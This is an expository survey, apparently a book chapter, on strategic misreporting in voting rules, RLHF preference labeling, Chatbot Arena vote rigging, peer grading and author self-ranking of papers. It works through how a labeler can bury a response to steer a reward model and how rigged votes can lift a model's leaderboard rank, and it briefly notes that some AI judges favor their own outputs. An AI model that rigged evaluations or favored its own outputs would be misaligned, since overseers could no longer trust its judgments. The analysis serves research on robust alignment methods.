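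The company could get a full ranking by drawing one voter at random in the same way and adopting their entire ballot. This treats voters alike, follows every unanimous preference and gives nobody a reason to lie, so Eberl and Lederer's impossibility result holds only for rules that don't use chance. But drawing one voter discards everyone else's judgment. If 25 raters independently order a pair correctly 70% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, while a randomly drawn rater is right only 70% of the time. The loss is smaller when voters disagree because their tastes differ, since there may then be no correct order to find.

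### Paying a voter with the items

With only one voter, Gibbard's lottery over pairs becomes the random-pair payment from economics experiments described earlier. If there are four items, the participant receives their first choice half the time, their second a third of the time, their third a sixth of the time and their last never. Swapping two neighboring items in an honest ranking moves a one-sixth chance from the item they prefer to the one they like less, so an honest ranking is strictly best, however much they value each item and however they feel about risk.

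Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019), in *Coarse Preference Elicitation*, worked out what else such payments can elicit. In their strictest setting, participants may not trust the experimenter's probabilities, so honesty must be at least as good as any lie whatever the draw, and better for at least one draw. They prove that a payment can elicit a piece of information about preferences in this setting exactly when choices from some list of menus would reveal that information and nothing more. For example, choices from every pair of items reveal the full ranking, while a choice from a single menu of all the items reveals only the favorite.

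For each draw, the items that a participant could receive by changing their reply form a menu. An honest reply must always get them the best item on that menu, so it reveals what they would choose from each draw's menu. Two participants who would make the same choices from every menu would receive the same items, so the payment couldn't give them a strict incentive to reply differently from each other.

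An experimenter can learn more when participants know the probability of each item being drawn. For example, to learn someone's least favorite item, the experimenter can ask which one to exclude and then draw one of the rest with equal probability. This method fails if the participant suspects that some items are more likely to be drawn than others.

Even with known probabilities, no payment can get people to reveal honestly which of three items they rank in the middle if that is all they are asked. Suppose one person values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, while another values them at 0, 2 and 2.5. Both should reply "B," so both must expect more from the lottery they get for replying "B" than from the one for "A." A third person whose values are the averages, 1.5, 2 and 1.25, must then also expect more from replying "B." But this person ranks the items B, A, C and should reply "A." Asking for the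 full ranking avoids the problem, so an experimenter may have to ask for it even when they need only the middle item.

#### Using the answers afterward

Azrieli and colleagues extend the method to several people by choosing one person at random, with equal probability, running that person's lottery, and giving everyone the result. Every voter is then strictly better off being honest, whatever the others report. But this works only if the company lets the lottery determine the outcome. If it collects rankings this way and then uses them in a Borda count whose result the voters care about, they again have a reason to misreport.

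The company could run the lottery only some of the time and use the Borda winner otherwise. Suppose it will deploy one of the four answers, and the third voter in the Borda example values B, A, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Reporting B, C, D, A makes B the Borda winner instead of A, a gain of 1 for that voter. It also lowers the expected value of the voter's own lottery by 0.5, but the company uses that voter's lottery only a third of the times it runs one. If ties go to A and the voter knows the other ballots, the voter does at least as well by ranking honestly only if the company uses a lottery at least six times out of seven.

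### Living with a manipulable rule

Companies may reasonably choose a good rule that voters can sometimes manipulate over a poor one that they can't. Defenders of this choice argue that voters usually lack the information or computing power to manipulate the rule, or that one vote among many hardly matters.

#### What voters know about each other

The Borda count does reward honest ballots when voters know nothing about how others will vote. Suppose a voter considers every ranking equally likely for each of the other voters, and the company breaks ties at random. The chance that a pair ends up in the voter's preferred order then depends only on how many more points the voter gives the preferred item than the other. An honest ballot gives the preferred item more points in every pair, so it maximizes the expected number of pairs in the voter's preferred order.

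A little information is enough to remove this protection. Suppose the third voter in the opening example knows only that A and B are the favorites. Each of the other two voters is equally likely to report A, B, C, D or B, A, C, D, and ties go in alphabetical order. An honest ballot makes the combined ranking match the voter's true ranking three quarters of the time. Reporting B, C, D, A does so every time, so the voter can bury A without risk. Raters who know which chatbot is popular may know enough to do the same.

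#### How hard it is to find a useful lie

Conitzer and Walsh survey research on whether the difficulty of computing a manipulation could deter voters. Much of it studies the problem of deciding whether a voter who knows all the other ballots can make a particular item win. Under the Borda count, one voter can solve this problem quickly by putting that item first and then filling each lower place with any item that can go there without overtaking it. With two voters acting together, the problem becomes NP-hard. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, it is NP-hard even for one voter.

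These results offer little protection on short lists, because a voter ranking four answers can try all 24 ballots. NP-hardness also concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones may be easy. Conitzer and Walsh report that in Walsh's experiments, an algorithm often quickly found ways to manipulate instant-runoff votes, even with hundreds of candidates.

#### One vote among many

A single ballot can change the result only when the vote is close. Suppose each voter other than the manipulator is equally likely to report A, B, C, D or B, A, C, D. Burying A changes which answer comes first 25% of the time with two other voters, about 8% of the time with 100, and 0.8% of the time with 10,000. If one answer has a clear lead, the chance is far smaller. Each voter therefore has little to gain from manipulation in a large electorate, but that protection is missing when a company collects only three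 rankings per question.

Voters can still have a reason to misreport in a large electorate, because burying A carries almost no risk for a voter when C and D are far behind. If many voters do this, the result can be much worse than if only one did. Suppose 100 voters are evenly split between A and B as their first choice, and each buries the other favorite by reporting A, C, D, B or B, C, D, A. A and B then receive 150 points each and C wins with 200, although every voter prefers both A and B to C.

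#### What people actually do

The experiments in Conitzer and Walsh's survey test algorithms, so they show what a well-equipped voter could do, not how often people try it. Evidence from other settings is mixed. In the urn experiment described earlier, many students misreported even though honesty gave them the best chance of winning, so people don't always find the report that serves them best. But the winner of the 2017 basketball contest simulated his competitors' entries before choosing his own, and a voter with similar software could do the same with ballots.

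If only some voters manipulate, they gain influence at the expense of those who are less informed or more honest. Conitzer and Walsh count this among the harms of manipulable rules, along with the effort voters waste on strategy and the information the organizer loses. For example, a company that receives the ballot B, C, D, A can't tell whether the rater put A last because they think it is the worst answer or because they think it is the strongest rival to B.

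## Preference rankings that train reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company splits each labeler's ranking into pairs, uses the pairs to fit a reward model that assigns each response a numerical reward, and trains a chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. A labeler who cares how the chatbot behaves has the same reasons to misreport as the voters in the previous section.

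### From a ranking to a chatbot

A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model r is usually a language model with a numerical output. The company trains it to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the logistic loss described earlier applied to the winner's reward minus the loser's. Because the model takes the text of a response as input, it can also score responses that no labeler has ranked.

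Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how the company then trains the chatbot's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible response. The training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy. If nothing else limits the policy, the best one is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

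where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If β is 5, a reward advantage of 0.4 multiplies one response's odds against another by e², or about 7.4. A small error in the rewards can therefore change the chatbot's behavior a great deal.

Splitting rankings into pairs also loses information. Suppose half the labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if all six orders were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of labeler in a mixed group requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences.

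The company can instead fit whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, using each ranking's negative log-probability as the loss. This still produces only one number per response.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the earlier result that a logistic fit orders items by total wins if all pairs are compared equally often. For a single prompt, let p(y, z) be the share of labelers who prefer response y to response z. They assume that the company has unlimited data and draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, and that the model can give each response any reward.

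1. The Borda score of y is the average of p(y, z) over its opponents z. This is y's overall win rate.
2. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference. The derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), where σ is the logistic function, so this average must be zero.
3. The Borda score of y therefore equals the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)). The fitted model reproduces each response's overall win rate, though not necessarily its win rate against each opponent.
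4. That average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in the third step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) apply the result to RLHF and conclude that labelers have an incentive to misreport. They also add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that the loss has a minimum.

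The last step of the proof relies on every response being compared with the same mix of responses, so changing the mix can change the order of their rewards. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B. With only these two responses, A gets the higher reward. Now suppose we add a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with the copy. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with the copy, an average of 70%, so B now gets the higher reward.

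Win rates also ignore how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it, but the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it, even though everyone ranks honestly. A labeler from the minority could try to counter this by ranking the strongest competitor to the answer that mentions the grant last.

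### Burying a response in the training data

The three voters from the Borda example can serve as labelers. Two honestly rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the third honestly ranks them B, A, C, D. Each labeler judges every pair equally often and has a 10% chance of reversing each label by mistake. Without these mistakes, D would lose every comparison, and the fit would push its reward down without limit. If D's reward is set to 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the following rewards, with win rates in parentheses.

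| Reports | A | B | C | D | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 3.25 (81%) | 2.85 (72%) | 1.34 (37%) | 0 (10%) | A, B, C, D |
| The third labeler reports B, C, D, A | 1.60 (63%) | 1.92 (72%) | 0.99 (46%) | 0 (19%) | B, A, C, D |

The third labeler already ranked B above A, so the labeler lies only about how A compares with C and D. These lies lower A's win rate and leave B's unchanged. If all four responses start out equally likely and β is 5, the trained chatbot's chance of giving A falls from 88% to 17%, and its chance of giving B rises from 12% to 82%.

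Fitting whole rankings doesn't prevent this. Without any mistaken labels, the Plackett–Luce model gives A a 67% chance of ranking first and B a 33% chance when everyone is honest. If the third labeler dishonestly ranks A lower, A's chance falls to 23% and B's rises to 54%.

A single labeler has this much power only in a small group. In a large pool with the same two-to-one split, half of the labelers who prefer B (a sixth of the whole pool) would have to bury A for the two responses to tie.

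#### Using the majority's label

Halpern and colleagues report that many companies replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The learned order then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the example, burying A now achieves nothing, because two of the three labelers still prefer A to every other response.

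Labelers can still manipulate the Copeland rule in other cases, because it is majority-consistent and the previous section's impossibility result therefore applies. Majority labels also record a 51% preference the same way as a unanimous one.

#### When the reward model is too simple

The link to the Borda count can fail to hold if the model can't assign an arbitrary reward to each response. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the fitted model may then rank a response below one that every labeler considers worse.

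A version of their simplest example needs only one labeler, who values a response at half its first feature plus its second. Response A has features 1 and 0, B has 0 and 0, and C has −0.01 and 0.01, so the labeler ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the reward model also adds up weighted features, but its weight vector must have length 1. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, which separates A from the other two, so C gets a slightly lower reward than B. Correcting the order of B and C would barely reduce the loss, because their features are so similar.

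Conflicting labels from different labelers can limit the weights in the same way, even without an explicit restriction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks with bounded weights. With linear rewards, they recover unanimous preferences under idealized assumptions, including that the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly.

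Even a more detailed reward model can't fit preferences that form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a case in which two thirds of labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that can't tell A from C must give them equal rewards, but even one that can tell all three apart can't fit the cycle, because the three reward differences must add up to zero. In their experiments, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

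### Labelers who want to steer the chatbot

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who care only about the final policy. Each of k labelers judges n pairs of responses that the company chose in advance. A labeler's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as bluntness or length, and each labeler has their own weights. The company knows the features but not the weights, and wants the policy with the highest average value across labelers.

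Honest labels are random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model and the labeler's true weights. A labeler misreports by choosing false weights and labeling every pair as someone with those weights would. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude the strategy of drawing an honest label and then flipping it, because allowing it would confuse manipulation with correcting one's own random errors. Exaggeration still counts as misreporting, since a labeler who would choose A 73% of the time if honest but always chooses A is imitating someone with much larger weights.

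#### One strategic labeler is enough

Existing methods for labelers who disagree are not strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two labelers and two responses. Response A has feature values of ½ and ½, and response B has ¾ and 0. The first labeler cares only about the first feature and the second labeler only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total value of A is 1 and that of B is ¾, so a method that maximizes total value chooses A.

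The first labeler would get ¾ from B instead of ½ from A. If the first labeler claims to dislike the second feature as much as the other labeler likes it, the two preferences cancel out and the company chooses B. A similar lie also works against a method that maximizes the value to the worst-off labeler.

A lie can harm the other labelers far more than it helps the liar. Suppose ten labelers care only about feature 1 and an eleventh cares only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response A has 0.99 of feature 1 and nothing else. Response B has 0.1 of feature 2 and 0.995 of feature 3, which nobody cares about. The honest totals are 9.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about feature 3, with a weight of 10, B's reported total becomes 9.95 and the company chooses it. The liar gains 0.1, while the other ten together lose 9.9.

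This lie works only because the company accepts a weight of 10 from one labeler alongside everyone else's weight of 1. Scaling each labeler's weights to the same length would block this lie, but not the one in the two-labeler example, where B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

#### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value, however much data it has. The proof turns RLHF into a vote, so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

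1. Start with any set of ballots, and create one response for each item on them. Give each response a feature of its own, so that a labeler can value it independently of the others.
2. Give each voter's top response a value of 1 and the second a value just below 1. Give the rest values close to 0, in the order of the ballot.
3. Treat the response that the RLHF method chooses as the winner of the vote. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule. It must then either have a dictator or allow at most two possible winners.
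4. Suppose the first labeler is the dictator and ranks A first and B second, while all the others rank B first and A last. The method chooses A, which has a total value of 1. B has a total value of almost k.
5. If only two responses can ever win, suppose all the labelers put two other responses at the top. The winner then has almost no value to anyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Gibbard's theorem on lotteries to extend the bound to methods that use chance. This step has a gap because the theorem covers schemes in which honesty is best for any values consistent with a voter's ranking, while the construction above fixes the values.

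Suppose the company knows that all labelers value their top two responses almost equally and the others at almost nothing. It could nearly always choose the response that appears most often in labelers' top two, and occasionally run the random-pair lottery for one labeler instead. A labeler who lied could gain almost nothing from the usual method and would lose more in the lottery. Labelers would then do best by ranking honestly, and the total value would be close to the maximum. A different proof may still establish the bound for lotteries when the company doesn't know the values.

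### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps.

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Draw a confidence region around each labeler's estimate, containing the weights that are reasonably consistent with the labels.
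3. Choose one set of weights from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Collect all the medians that different choices could produce.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value under the least favorable of these medians.

The main assumption is that the company can move each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, so the method is exactly strategyproof if the company knows the reported weights.

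Without this assumption, taking the median can reward a labeler for lying. Take the two responses from the earlier example, with features ½ and ½ for A and ¾ and 0 for B, and let three labelers have weights (3, 1), (1, 0.4) and (0, 2). The median weights are 1 and 1, which give A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.75. The first labeler prefers B and can make it win by claiming a weight of 0 on the second feature. That lowers the second median weight to 0.4 and A's value to 0.7, while B's value stays at 0.75. Features of real text, such as length and detail, often vary together.

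When the company has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, a labeler may gain a little by misreporting. With high probability the gain is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons give less information about some of the policies the company could choose. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler roughly halves this limit. Labelers may still exaggerate the size of their weights, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this doesn't worsen their guarantee on the policy's quality.

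If the comparisons cover the best policy well, that guarantee limits the loss in average value to roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term unchanged, which is eight times as many in total.

The first term also needs an assumption that the proof leaves out. It treats the median weight as close to the average weight when there are many labelers, but this can fail if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so the company should raise the feature. The median is −1 no matter how many labelers the company hires, so the method lowers the feature. The college admissions example has the same problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues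 report no experiments, so it is unclear how often real labelers' weights are this lopsided.

### How often the worst case arises

In the proof of the 1/k bound, the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses random dictatorship, the lottery from the previous section, to test how much a strategyproof method loses on real preferences. A company could draw a labeler separately for each question, or train one chatbot whose random answers give every labeler the same, or nearly the same, expected value.

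In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable value when a small group cares intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and chatbot responses (2,387 people in the chatbot data). It lost only a limited fraction of the best total value in all four datasets, and lost less where people agreed more. This suggests that the datasets lacked the extreme conflicts that cause the worst case. However, some people in the chatbot data did worse than they would have if the model had answered at random.

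The test measures value on questions with two options, where the model picks an answer at random with probabilities based on its rewards. Under these conditions, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if labelers never choose at random and training and use involve the same questions. The result differs from the burying example because the chatbot there uses its rewards differently.

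Suppose the third labeler values B, A, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the chatbot always chooses between two of the four responses drawn at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, burying A lowers the labeler's expected value from 2.08 to 1.94, because the chatbot chooses C or D over A more often. If the chatbot can give any of the four responses, as in the earlier calculation with β at 5, burying A raises the expected value from 2.12 to 2.82, because C and D remain unlikely. Chatbots usually write their own responses, which is closer to the second case.

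Even with two options, labelers whose honest choices are partly random gain by exaggerating. Someone who prefers A 70% of the time would do better by always choosing A. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF comes close to random dictatorship when labelers are decisive about every question, so the problem is greatest when labelers are nearly indifferent.

### Payments, weights and limits on influence

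A company could also charge labelers for the influence they have. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, each person pays the amount by which their report lowers the total value to everyone else. Suppose the four responses are worth $3, $2, $1 and $0 to each labeler, in order of that labeler's honest ranking. If everyone reports honestly, A wins with a total value of $8, against $7 for B. If the third labeler instead ranks A last by reporting B, C, D, A, B wins by $7 to $6. The labeler gains $1 but must pay $2, because the other two labelers get $4 from B instead of $6 from A.

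These payments require monetary values, which a ranking doesn't give. They also have to cover the labeler's whole interest in the chatbot, which could be much larger than a labeling wage. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several adaptations of VCG payments to RLHF but think payments are often impractical.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to set outcomes and payments, mainly for auctions, while penalizing the most that anyone could gain by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search for profitable lies can miss some, so a trained system may appear to reward honesty when it doesn't.

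Another approach, by Hao and Duan, adjusts labelers' weights over time. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, labelers report one after another, and the company averages their feedback while learning who is most accurate. A labeler who lies therefore risks losing influence later. Hao and Duan assume that labelers want to change the estimated rewards, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they care about the resulting policy. Reweighting also needs a standard of accuracy, and on matters of taste it could reduce the influence of honest labelers with unusual opinions.

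Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accept that groups may misreport their preferences, but limit how much a group can gain by doing so. Under their condition, no group can make its favorite response certain to win unless the group includes everyone. RLHF without a penalty for changing the policy fails this condition, because in the burying example one labeler out of three can make B certain to win. Random dictatorship meets it, since B's chance of winning stays at one third however that labeler orders the other responses.

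However, a company can't use random dictatorship if it has kept only pooled pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example, where every pair splits 50–50, A might be the favorite of half the labelers or of a third. Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy that roughly respects them. A company that records who submitted each ranking can calculate the shares directly.

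### Rigging public votes

Public websites that compare chatbots are easier to manipulate than a company's own labeling program, because anyone can vote. *Chatbot Arena* shows users responses from two anonymous models, asks them to pick the better one, and ranks the models based on these votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines how someone could raise a chosen model's ranking.

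One way to raise a chosen model's rank is to recognize its responses, for example with a hidden watermark or a trained classifier, and always vote for them. This is inefficient because the site compared more than 190 models, and only about 1% of comparisons involved any given one. Voting strategically in comparisons between other models as well is more efficient, because each vote changes the ratings of the models in it and so can lower a rival or otherwise affect the chosen model's rank. The third labeler in the burying example helped B in the same way, by lying only about pairs that didn't include B.

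In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The researchers tested several defenses and concluded that preventing rigging needs more work. The attacks were simulated, so they show that rigging is feasible but don't show whether anyone has done it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport their preferences to make a chatbot favor their own views, but none of the studies discussed here documents a paid labeler doing so. Manipulation in a single ranking would be hard to distinguish from unusual taste. Golden questions could catch the lie in the burying example, because all three labelers honestly prefer A to both C and D, but they probably wouldn't catch a lie confined to close comparisons.

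## Rankers who own the items or compete with them

Labelers who want to steer a chatbot have an indirect stake in their rankings, but people who rank their own work or their competitors' work have a direct one. Students who grade one another's homework for a class rank may want to lower their classmates' standing. A scientist who ranks their own papers for the conference reviewing them may want to push every paper up. Some AI judges also favor their own outputs.

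### Ranking one's competitors

A student who ranks classmates but not themselves can't add to their own points, but they can still rise by giving fewer points to someone just ahead of them.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, used a game to find out how people do this. Fifty-five students in a graduate AI course each played five rounds. In each round, each of the 20 players had a different value from 1 to 20. Every player saw the values of four others and ranked them, and a Borda count combined all the rankings into a final order. An honest ranking listed the highest value first. The students played the first four rounds against computer programs that always ranked honestly, and the fifth against one another.

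Stelmakh and colleagues grouped the students' strategies using their rankings and written explanations. The percentages leave out students whose strategy was unclear (5 in round 1, 4 in round 4 and 18 in round 5).

| Strategy | Ranking by a player with value 10 who sees 16, 12, 7 and 2 | Effect on own place if the others are honest | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the true order | 2, 7, 12, 16 | None on average | 50% | 3% | 6% |
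| Put the closest rivals last | 2, 16, 7, 12 | Helps at every value | 37% | 96% | 78% |
| Reverse if in the top half, otherwise be honest | 16, 12, 7, 2 | Helps in the top half | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Put better players last | 2, 7, 16, 12 | Helps on average but can hurt | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Put worse players last | 12, 16, 7, 2 | Never helps | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Put the closest rivals last on a folded scale | 2, 16, 7, 12 | Helps on average but can hurt | 0% | 0% | 16% |

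Reversing the order lowers the better players but raises the worse ones, who may then overtake the dishonest ranker. Ranking the closest rivals last works better because the top places go to players who are too far ahead to catch or too far behind to be a threat. Most students discovered this within three rounds, helped by a hint after the second round and feedback on whether each ranking had beaten a random one.

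In the fifth round, some students expected the others to bury their closest rivals. Players near either end of the scale have fewer close rivals, so they suffer less from this. These students therefore measured how far each player, including themselves, was from the nearer end of the scale, and buried the players whose distances were closest to their own.

The researchers had told the students to manipulate, so the game shows how people do it but not how often they would unprompted. In *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, Olckers and Walsh (2022) survey evidence from real settings. Employees competing for promotion gave coworkers lower grades, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favored friends and family in their reports.

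A ranking makes cheating harder than a set of scores does, because a ranker can't give every rival the lowest score. They have to put somebody first, so the best lie depends on the liar's own standing.

Stelmakh and colleagues use that dependence to detect manipulation. Their test measures how much each ranking helps its author's own place compared with a random ranking, then checks whether the benefit is larger than it would be if the authors' names were shuffled. With the true order, the test detected manipulation in 57% to 100% of samples from the first four rounds, but in only 9% from the fifth. Without it, the test detected manipulation in at most 17% of samples from any round. The test is designed to detect lies that succeed, and a lie that would work against honest rivals may fail when the rivals are lying too.

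### When nobody can affect their own place

An organizer can instead remove the motive by using an impartial rule, under which no one's report affects their own place. With two competitors, an impartial ranking has to ignore both reports, because moving one competitor also moves the other.

Larger groups allow more honest ranking systems. Altman and Tennenholtz studied systems in which members approve or disapprove of one another, as web pages do by linking, and care only about their own rank. They worked out which combinations of several basic properties are compatible with honest reporting, and showed that even in larger groups no honest system has all of them. Ranking members by approvals, for example, rewards dishonesty, because a member tied with a rival can move ahead by withdrawing their approval of that rival.

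The usual solution is partitioning. Suppose 20 students compete for four prizes. The teacher divides them at random into two groups of ten, asks each student to rank only the other group, and uses those rankings to award two prizes in each group. A student's ranking therefore can't affect who wins in their own group. To get a full ranking of all 20, the teacher can give one group the odd places and the other the even places.

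The drawback is that good students can lose because too many of them are in the same group. Even if every report is accurate, the four best students all win only if they are split two and two, which has a 42% chance. Half the time, one of them misses out, and 9% of the time two do.

Olckers and Walsh emphasize that a fixed number of prizes causes much of the trouble. An impartial rule that must always name a winner may have to choose someone nobody nominated. The results improve if the organizer can award an extra prize or withhold one.

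Partitioning also discards each student's opinion of their own group, and Stelmakh and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers put in less effort under impartial rules. Partitioning doesn't stop a student from helping a friend in the other group either. To decide whether it is worth the loss of accuracy, an organizer needs to know how much students cheat, which is why Stelmakh and colleagues wanted a way to measure the cheating.

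### Ranking one's own papers

Authors often know more about their papers than reviewers do, but they also want good scores. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proposes a way to use their knowledge, called the Isotonic Mechanism. An author with several papers ranks them before seeing any reviews. The conference then replaces the reviewers' scores with the nearest scores that respect the author's ranking. If y₁, …, yₙ are the reviewers' scores in the order the author gave, the adjusted scores r₁, …, rₙ solve

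minimize (y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

A simple procedure finds the adjusted scores. It goes down the author's list and, whenever a paper scores higher than the one above it, gives both their average. It then repeats this with whole blocks of averaged papers until the scores no longer rise anywhere down the list. For example, suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the third paper above the second. In the author's order, the scores are 8, 4, 7 and 3. The 4 and 7 contradict the ranking, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Averaging never changes the total, so the author can only move points from one paper to another.

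#### Why the true order is best

Su proves that honesty is the author's best strategy under three assumptions. The author knows the true order. The reviewers' errors follow the same distribution however we rearrange the papers. The author wants to maximize the expected value of U(r₁) + … + U(rₙ), where U is convex, meaning each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before. Su argues convexity is plausible because a best-paper award is worth far more than an oral presentation, which is worth only slightly more than a poster.

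The result follows from looking at running totals.

1. Add up the reviewers' scores in the reported order and plot the running totals, starting from zero. Stretch a string over the top of the points. The slopes of the string are the adjusted scores. In the example, the totals are 8, 12, 19 and 22, and the string passes over the second point at 13.5, so its slopes are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.
2. Fix the error that falls on each place in the list. The comparison between two rankings is still fair, because the errors have the same distribution by place whichever ranking the author submits.
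3. The true order puts the best papers first. With the errors fixed, it therefore makes every running total at least as high as any other order does, and it leaves the final total the same.
4. Raising some of the points can't lower the string. The string for the true order is therefore at least as high everywhere and has the same two ends.
5. The adjusted scores are then at least as spread out under the true order as under any other. By a standard result called Karamata's inequality, spreading out a list without changing its total never lowers the sum of a convex function.

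Suppose two papers have true qualities of 6 and 4, and the reviewers' errors on the first and second papers listed are equally likely to be +2 and −2 or −2 and +2. If the author ranks the papers honestly, the adjusted scores are 8 and 2 in the first case and 5 and 5 in the second. If the author reverses the ranking, they are 6 and 4 in the first case and 5 and 5 in the second. An author who values each paper at the square of its score therefore expects a total value of 59 from the honest ranking and 51 from the reversed one.

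The honest ranking's advantage depends on convexity. If every extra point is worth the same, all rankings tie. If each extra point is worth less than the one before, Karamata's inequality reverses, and the honest ranking is the worst one the author could submit.

#### Why the conference can ask only for comparisons

A conference might also want to know whether a paper deserves at least a 7, but Su proves that the same method doesn't guarantee an honest answer to that question. He treats a question as a division of all possible lists of true scores into regions. The author names a region, and the conference moves the reviewers' scores to the nearest point in it. This guarantees honest answers for every nondecreasing convex U only if each boundary between neighboring regions lies where two papers have equal scores.

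To see why, suppose the reviewers make no errors and the true scores R₁, …, Rₙ are just to one side of a boundary. An honest answer leaves the scores alone. A lie pushes them slightly across the boundary, in some direction a₁, …, aₙ. The author's gain is roughly proportional to

a₁U′(R₁) + … + aₙU′(Rₙ)

where U′ is the value of an extra point. This sum can't be positive, or the author would lie. It can't be negative either, because an author just across the boundary could lie in the opposite direction. So it must be zero for every U that an author might have.

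Suppose all the scores at that point on the boundary are different. Some author cares only about extra points on the highest-scoring paper, so a must be zero for that paper. Another cares equally about the top two, so a must be zero for the second as well. Continuing down the list, a must be zero for every paper and so has no direction, which means there can't be a boundary there.

Even a question about the size of the gap between two papers can reward a false answer. Suppose the conference asks whether the first paper is at least 2 points better than the second, and the true scores are 5.9 and 4.1. A false "yes" moves the scores to 6 and 4, which an author with convex utility prefers. Such a question can reward honesty only if the cutoff is zero, so that it asks which paper is better. Su shows that no question works for an author with a single paper, who has nothing to compare it with.

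Some questions about order also give authors a reason to lie. If the conference asks only whether one particular full order is correct, an author whose papers are nearly equal may gain by falsely saying no. But the conference can safely ask for separate rankings within fixed groups of papers. It can also ask for a coarse ranking, such as the top tenth, the next tenth and so on, if it sets the group sizes in advance.

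A full ranking is the most detailed report of this kind, and it can make the adjusted scores much more accurate than the raw scores. If true qualities stay within a fixed range, the total squared error of the adjusted scores grows at most with the cube root of the number of papers, while the total squared error of the raw scores grows in proportion to that number.

### Authors who count acceptances

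Many authors mainly want as many papers accepted as possible. This goal isn't convex, because once a paper's score passes the acceptance threshold, raising it further gains the author nothing.

Suppose an author has one strong paper with a true score of 2 and two weak papers with true scores of −1, the reviewers make no errors, and the conference accepts papers that score above 0.

| Author's ranking | Adjusted scores, in the author's order | Accepted |
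|---|---|---|
| Strong, weak, weak (honest) | 2, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Weak, strong, weak | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 2 |
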